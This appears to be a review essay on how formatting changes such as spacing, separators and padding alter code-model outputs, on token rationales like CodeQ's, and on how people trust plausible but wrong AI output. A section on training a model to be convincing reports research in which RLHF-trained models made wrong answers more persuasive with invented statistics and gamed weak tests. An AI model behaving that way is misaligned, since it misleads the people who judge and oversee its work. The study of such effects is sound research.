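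They tested small, medium and large versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The average flip rate, which the study calls sensitivity, was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Here are the averages for the spacing rules:

| Model size | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10.22% | 7.07% | 8.36% |
| Medium | 10.99% | 8.87% | 8.71% |
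| Large | 8.51% | 5.71% | 6.26% |

The largest model in each family was the least affected by changes in spacing, but size made no significant difference when names changed. The naming test is also less clean. Changing `total_area` to `TOTAL_AREA` doesn't affect how the program runs, but it can mislead a reader because programmers usually reserve capitals for values that never change.

Most rules had little effect on overall accuracy. Averaged over the nine models, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.90 points to a gain of 0.32. The largest single loss was for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, which fell from 43.15% to 34.88% on Java when the researchers added a space after every operator. The largest Qwen model fell from 70.41% to 70.28% under the same rule.

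Li, Deng and Nie found that flips were more common when a rewrite changed how names were split. For the largest Qwen model, the flip rate under the naming rules was 10.57% when the split changed and 6.58% when it didn't. Changes in splitting therefore explain only part of the effect.

They also suggest that models do worse with rare formatting. A GitHub search found "()" in Java code about 144 million times, but "( )" only 195,000 times. Rarity does not fully explain the drops in accuracy either. A space between a full stop and a name is fairly common, yet it lowered average accuracy on Java by 1.15 points, while the far rarer space between a closing bracket and a full stop lowered it by only 0.16.

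*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* provides stronger evidence that tokenizers are part of the problem. In this 2026 study, a model with 7 billion parameters solved from 0% to 34.15% of HumanEval depending on the whitespace at the end of the prompt, while a similar model that read raw bytes instead of tokens stayed stable. Extra space may have produced a sequence of tokens that the first model rarely saw in training, so a large change in output after a small change in spacing doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats spaces as evidence about the task.

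Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, had two small models write formal checks for 40 hardware programs, then added redundant parentheses to the programs. This made 21.8% of one model's correct checks wrong and 27.0% of the other's.

The second model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, lost only 4.1 points of overall accuracy because many of its wrong checks became right. When Aditi renamed the variables instead, its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 63.7%, but 19.5% of the checks it had originally got right became wrong.

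*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that models used as coding agents are also sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured, and that their ranking by robustness can change when they run inside a different agent.

### The character between examples

Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real question, and something has to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including commas, hashes and line breaks, while keeping the examples and questions the same. These are the results on MMLU:

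| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 41.5% (hash) | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% ("at" sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 69.3% |

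The gap between the best and worst scores exaggerates the effect of a typical choice of separator. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and its score with the question mark was more than four standard deviations below its average. Most separators must have given scores much closer to 69%.

A separator also carries some meaning, because it shows where one example ends and the next begins. When the researchers added a line specifying which character separated the examples, Qwen's average rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the larger Llama model's from 73.7% to 76.5%. This suggests that the models had trouble finding the boundaries.

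An experiment on looking up entries in a list supports this. Llama-3.1-8B's attention score for the correct entry's key was 25% higher when entries were separated by a line break instead of a space. A person would also find entries easier to tell apart on separate lines. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on text with varied separators didn't make it more robust, possibly because the training data contained no prompts with solved examples.

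Scoring may explain some of the differences. Kostić and colleagues measured 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with no solved examples, compared with 52.0% in the separator study with the model's best separator. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the separator study's format may have led the model to give answers that the scoring program couldn't read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analysed 140,000 outputs from four models, found that changes in format affected accuracy largely by changing whether a program could extract the answer.

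*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to research on prompt wording. The researchers gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy across these versions had a standard deviation of 28 points with a common automatic scoring method, but only 0.5 points when another language model graded the answers. However, models used as graders have accepted answers with no content.

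To check the model's grading, Hua and colleagues had people judge answers to 300 questions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 prompts. The researchers conclude that wording has little effect on correctness, but correctness changed at least once for the other 27%. As with the hardware checks, the average was stable even though many individual answers changed. The study didn't vary separators, so it can't show how much of their effect comes from scoring.

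### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It changes well-known benchmarks in several ways, including typos, paraphrases and "padding", which adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of a prompt. Of these, padding comes closest to testing punctuation. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy from each group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

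| Model | Padding | Typos and other changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 points | 6.49 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.41 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.47 | 8.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.65 | 7.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.61 | 9.42 |

Romanou and colleagues argue that the most capable models are about as sensitive to changes in a prompt as smaller ones. This is true of changes to words, but not of added punctuation and whitespace, which lowered scores by less than 2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and by 5 to 22 points for the open models. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the results don't show how the newest models behave.

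Putting spaces around punctuation marks had little effect on the ranking of the six open models. The rank correlation between the original and edited tests was about 0.9, where 1 means the same order. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67.

The researchers checked a sample of the edited questions with a language model, and had experts check the riskier kinds of edit. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the question kept all the information needed to answer it. Random variation is a harder problem because they ran each test only once, so some of the flips might have happened even if they had asked the same question twice.

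Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate, but only slightly reduced the average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Why importance and behaviour can disagree

A rationale shows which tokens are enough to produce a prediction, and a behavioural test shows whether a particular edit changes it. The two can give opposite impressions of the same token. For example, the invented film-review classifier from earlier rates "The film was slow ." as negative with a confidence of 0.97, and at a threshold of 0.75 the only sufficient subset of tokens is the full stop.

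Suppose that an exclamation mark adds 2.2 to the classifier's total, compared with 2.4 for the full stop. Replacing the full stop with an exclamation mark lowers the confidence only to 0.96. Deleting the full stop lowers it to 0.73, so the label is still "negative". The rationale attributes the prediction entirely to the full stop, but neither edit changes the label.

BERT may be a real example of this. Clark and colleagues found that its deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas, but in another study, removing punctuation lowered its accuracy on MNLI by only about 2 points. The comparison is only suggestive, because attention is a poor measure of influence and the two studies used BERT on different tasks. A punctuation mark can also matter mainly because the model stores information about earlier text at its position, in which case another mark might work equally well.

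The opposite can happen too. The word "The" adds nothing to the classifier's total, so masking it has no effect and no rationale needs it. But suppose the tokenizer treats "THE" as a different token, which adds −4 to the original total of 3.4:

```
total with "THE"  = 3.4 − 4         = −0.6
confidence        = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.35
```

The label changes to "positive", although the sentence means the same and the word had no importance. A rationale for the original sentence can't reveal this because it covers only the tokens in that sentence. Similarly, no rationale for ".factorial" can include a space that the programmer hasn't typed. Adding the space also changes the tokens around it, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the space itself was responsible.

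Flips are also more likely when a model gives its top two answers similar probabilities. At 0.51 and 0.49, for example, almost any edit could reverse their order, including one unrelated to punctuation. Researchers can account for this by comparing flip rates among predictions with similar confidence. They can also run the unedited input several times to see how often the answer changes without an edit.

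A changed answer after an edit that keeps the meaning is evidence that a model is sensitive to form, but it isn't enough to show overinterpretation, because the model may still have used every meaningful word in the input. A more direct behavioural test is to change the meaning and see whether the answer stays the same. For example, BERT gave the same answer for "No, god is good" and "No god is good", even though the comma changes the meaning.

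## Trust in output that looks right and is logically wrong

A model that relies on surface patterns might write a program that is neatly laid out and obeys every rule of grammar but does the wrong thing. Khati and colleagues draw this conclusion from CodeQ's category counts. They write that a developer "must be cautious of outputs that are syntactically plausible but logically flawed". Their warning depends on a chain of three claims:

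1. The model relies on surface form more than on meaning.
2. As a result, its output can be well formed but logically wrong.
3. People judge output partly by its form, so they trust it too much.

The counts are weak evidence that the model favours surface form, because there is no base rate to compare them with. The claim that people trust flawed code too much needs separate evidence, since they may do so whatever caused the flaws. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches the output's reliability. Developers are equally poorly calibrated if they accept everything from a bad model or reject everything from a good one.

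### Does reliance on form cause logical errors?

Well-formed but wrong code is common. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes a 2022 evaluation of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, in which 91.5% of the generated code was valid but only 28.7% of the tasks were fully correct. Models have improved greatly since then, but people still encounter such errors. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 70.7% had received code that was syntactically correct but logically wrong.

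These figures don't show what caused the errors. A program is valid if it follows the language's grammar, but it is correct only if it also does what the task requires, which is much harder to achieve. Human programmers also write code that runs but gives wrong results. A model could use every relevant word in a task description and still choose the wrong method.

A better test would compare the rationales behind correct and incorrect programs for similar tasks. The claim would be supported if the rationales behind incorrect programs more often left out decisive words such as "at most". CodeQ's published results don't include this comparison. Evidence from other models is mixed. Results from the image studies conflict on whether wrong predictions rest on smaller subsets of the input, and Kou and colleagues could link only a minority of incorrect programs to attention patterns.

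### The CodeQ user study

Khati and colleagues also tested whether people's explanations of a model's output match those from CodeQ. They approached 86 experts and kept 37 complete responses, 15 from researchers and 22 from students. Each participant saw five Python completions and five Java tests, of which two were correct and eight contained errors.

The participants first picked the tokens they thought were responsible for part of each output and judged whether the output was correct. They then saw CodeQ's rationales for the same outputs and rated how much they agreed with the rationales.

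The researchers measured the overlap between the two sets of tokens with Jaccard similarity:

```
Jaccard similarity = tokens in both sets / tokens in either set
```

The similarity is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For example, CodeQ's rationale for "else" has seven tokens: "Python", "if", "If", a line break, "self", "context" and "=". If a developer picked only "if", the sets would share one token out of seven, a similarity of 1/7, or about 0.14. If the developer also picked a colon, which isn't in the rationale, the similarity would fall to 1/8, or about 0.13.

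| Task | Average Jaccard similarity | Agreement with CodeQ's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Python code completion | 0.074 | 53.6% |
| Java test generation | 0.306 | 62% |

Khati and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning diverges from that of experts. The overlap is low, but the "else" example shows that a sensible answer can also score low when the rationale is long. Two good programmers might easily pick different tokens to explain the same line, so the natural comparison would be how much the participants agreed with one another, which the published results don't report.

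The higher score for Java may not mean closer agreement either. CodeQ divides a Java file into five parts. If a person and a program each picked two of the five at random, their average Jaccard similarity would be 0.30. It is unclear whether the researchers compared these parts or individual tokens, but the two Jaccard scores are hard to compare without knowing the score expected by chance for each.

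Participants had to work out why a model had produced a particular output, and that output was usually wrong. A low score may therefore mean that people are poor at guessing what a model used, not that they would use different parts of the code to solve the task themselves. Their agreement ratings measure whether CodeQ's explanations are plausible, but provide little evidence of whether those explanations are faithful.

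The study can't show whether participants trusted wrong code, because the paper doesn't report their judgements of correctness. Those judgements also came before the explanations, so they couldn't show whether CodeQ helped anyone catch more errors. The favourable results are opinions, with 84% agreeing that CodeQ was useful for interpreting a model's output and 56% that it was useful for debugging a model. The study didn't compare CodeQ with any other explanation method. Khati and colleagues say CodeQ helps people calibrate their trust, but they advise caution about claims that it would help in real work.

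### Where programmers look and what models use

Even a real difference between human and machine reasoning would not prove that a model's output is bad. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between such differences and output quality. They used eye-tracking data from 27 programmers who had read Java methods and written short summaries of them. For 68 of these methods, the researchers compared how long and how often people looked at each part of the code with how much that part influenced six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama. They estimated that influence with SHAP, which masks different combinations of tokens and measures how the output changes.

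No model had a statistically significant correlation with any one measure of human gaze on more than 22% of the methods. That is more than the 5% expected by chance, but some of the correlations were positive and others negative, so the models and people had no general tendency to focus on the same code. The models agreed with one another much more, and any two of them had a significant correlation on about 85% of the methods.

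An expert also rated the models' summaries for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. None of these ratings correlated significantly with how closely a model's focus matched people's (correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13).

This doesn't show that no link exists. The analysis included only the cases with a significant correlation between human and model focus, about 48 judging by the reported p-values. With so few cases, a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The study also excluded brackets, semicolons and similar syntax, so its results don't apply to punctuation.

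The time a programmer spends looking at a word is also an imperfect measure of how much it influences their summary. They may only glance at a familiar "return" and spend much longer on a confusing variable name, even if "return" matters more to the summary. The models relied on comments more than people did, which is a sensible way to summarise code if the comments are accurate.

How closely a neural network's attention appears to match human attention can depend on which of its weights are compared. In *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Paltenghi and Pradel (2021) collected 1,508 records of human attention from 91 participants and compared them with the attention weights of neural networks. Human attention correlated moderately with the weights used to copy words from the code (0.49 and 0.47) but was mostly uncorrelated with the ordinary attention weights.

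Data on where programmers look may still be useful for training code models. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) reports that adding eye-tracking data raised the score of CodeT5, a small code model, by 7.16 on CodeBLEU, an automatic comparison with reference answers. But a model that attends to different parts of the code than programmers do isn't necessarily unreliable.

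### How well people spot plausible errors

The most direct recent evidence on judging plausible code comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that check a condition and raise an error if it is false. The incorrect assertions were all valid Python but logically wrong, and the participants knew that the functions were correct.

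The participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The researchers found no evidence that experience with programming, assertions or language models made people more accurate.

In the hardest case, a function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The incorrect assertion checks for [1, 1], keeping the duplicate from the first list, so it raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct one.

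At these rates, human review would be a weak filter. Suppose 10 out of 100 assertions are wrong. Reviewers as accurate as these participants would accept about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The share of errors would fall only from 10% to 7%, and the reviewers would have rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions.

The researchers didn't vary how the assertions looked, so the experiment doesn't show that neat form misled people. The researchers suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, or that finding an error may take more work than confirming that there isn't one. Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an assertion, but 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. They didn't accept everything, though. For one function that checks brackets, they rejected the incorrect assertion 82% of the time but accepted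 the correct one 18% of the time.

A smaller study by the same researchers fits the idea that superficial judgement causes mistakes. Ten other programmers made 50 judgements while thinking aloud. In 12 of these, they relied at least partly on intuition, such as a feeling that an assertion sounded right, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. But the programmers may have relied on intuition because those assertions were harder.

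Whether developers accept incorrect code may depend more on its complexity than on who they are told wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labelling a change as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), which used a different task, reports that people were better at checking and repairing faulty code when they knew a model had written it.

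### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that many developers are already wary of code from AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners about pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and 64.9% initially trusted requests from AI less than those from people. If they still had doubts after reviewing a request, 43.9% would block it if it came from an AI, and 19.4% would if it came from a person.

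In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often checked AI-written code. But they relied more on reading it (78.1%) than on automated tests (46.0%). The assertion experiment shows how unreliable reading can be.

The same caution applies to reasoning through critical cases. In the pull-request survey, 55.2% of practitioners considered this sufficient evidence to approve AI-written code, but only 28.5% considered it sufficient for code written by a person. In the think-aloud study, people who used a failing example to reject an assertion usually already suspected an error, so this method may not help much if the code looks right from the start.

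*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* provides the closest survey evidence that people who judge by form accept more errors. Only 25.0% of respondents said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Those who read more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and less often accepted code that later proved faulty (−0.53). These habits are self-reported, however, and careful readers may differ in other ways, such as having more time or working on simpler projects.

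### Confident wording and reliance

The form of an ordinary answer can also influence whether people trust it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited three groups of 45 bilingual participants, each group speaking English and a different other language. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

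When a reply expressed strong certainty, participants chose to rely on it 65.42% of the time on average, ranging from 54.54% in French to 78.91% in Japanese. Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than on those in English, so the same expression of doubt may not have the same effect in every language.

Whether relying on 65% of confident replies is too much depends on how often those replies are right. On a separate set of academic questions, about 85% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were correct, so that level of reliance isn't obviously excessive. Almost half of such answers from Llama-3.1-8B were wrong, so the same reliance would be much riskier.

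Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying how often people rely on confident wording by how often confident answers are wrong. For GPT-4o in English, this gives:

```
0.6634 × 0.1126 = 0.075, or about 7.5%
```

This calculation combines reliance on geography questions with errors on academic ones, and assumes that people would rely equally on right and wrong answers. It does not count people who accepted wrong answers. The participants never saw the answers, so they could not notice flaws in them. The study shows that wording affects reliance, but not that it makes people overlook bad logic.

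### Training a model to be convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* raised the possibility that training itself makes errors harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF and asked people to judge their output within a time limit.

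| Task | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, but their wrong answers became more convincing. On the reading questions, they sometimes supported wrong answers with invented statistics or subtle errors about cause and effect. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so tidiness was not why people accepted them. Some of these programs passed all the evaluators' tests. A program can seem right because it gives the right output in a few easy cases, and the training had rewarded that by using the two simplest tests for each problem.

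A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The program that scored the reading answers was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was true. The model being trained was given such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it.

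When the critics supplied the full story, used a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They found no sign that the model gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Their results cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce models like the original ones. But they tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human experiments, so their results don't refute the finding that people accepted more errors from the original models. According to the critics, the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic part of human evaluation.

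### Explanations tuned to look reasonable

The same problem can arise if people choose explanations by how sensible they seem, as Carter and colleagues warned. People would probably rate an explanation of the invented film-review classifier higher if it highlighted only "slow" than if it highlighted the full stop, but highlighting only "slow" would hide the classifier's dependence on the full stop.

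A person rating an explanation usually sees the input, the output and the explanation, but not the computation that produced the output, so they can't directly check whether the explanation describes that computation accurately. If developers keep the explanations with the highest ratings, they may select for plausibility and lose faithfulness without noticing.

This is why the 53.6% agreement with CodeQ's rationales for code completion shouldn't count as a fault, and why a higher figure wouldn't necessarily be better. A tool that always gave "if" as the reason for "else" might score very well, even when the model had used other tokens. Masking the highlighted tokens would help reveal this.

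A faithful explanation can also mislead people into doubting sound output. Khati and colleagues propose a tool that would warn a programmer when a variable name such as `filter_and_return_odds` strongly influenced the code. But that name describes the task quite well, so a good model should use it. Frequent warnings about such informative names could lead people to reject correct code or ignore the warnings.

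### Do explanations help people reject wrong output?

Kaufman and colleagues tested this by adding comments to some of the assertions, describing in English what each assertion checked. Some comments were exact, while others were wrong, too strict or missing a requirement. Even exact comments brought no significant improvement over no comment, although the researchers had predicted that comments would help.

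Incomplete comments were the most worrying. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with these comments, compared with 62.7% with no comments, yet their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The researchers treat the drop in accuracy as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that an incomplete comment may make people feel they understand code when they have missed a condition, because what the comment does say can be true and easy to read.

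These comments explained what an assertion did, not which tokens had led the model to write it, so the experiment doesn't directly test rationales like CodeQ's. It does show that people can find an explanation reassuring without becoming better at spotting errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a similar result from earlier experiments with AI decision aids, where explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right.

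A test of rationales would have to count correct and incorrect output separately, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would also reduce the number of errors they accept. Here is an invented example that starts from roughly the acceptance rates in the assertion experiment:

| Effect of the explanation | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 51% |
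| People become more suspicious of everything | 54% | 31% |
| People become better at telling the two apart | 74% | 31% |

Both kinds of explanation reduce the number of errors people accept by the same amount, but only the one in the last row improves calibration. Some participants should also see a plausible but false rationale. If it raises acceptance as much as a faithful one, people are responding to how reasonable the explanation seems rather than what it reveals about the model.

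Other aids may work better than explanations. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, people rely less on wrong advice when they have to work on a task before seeing the AI's answer, though this takes more effort. Marking likely errors in code can also draw programmers' attention to them. But in one study, highlighting tokens by the probability the model gave them didn't change what programmers did, which makes sense if a model can be confident for poor reasons.
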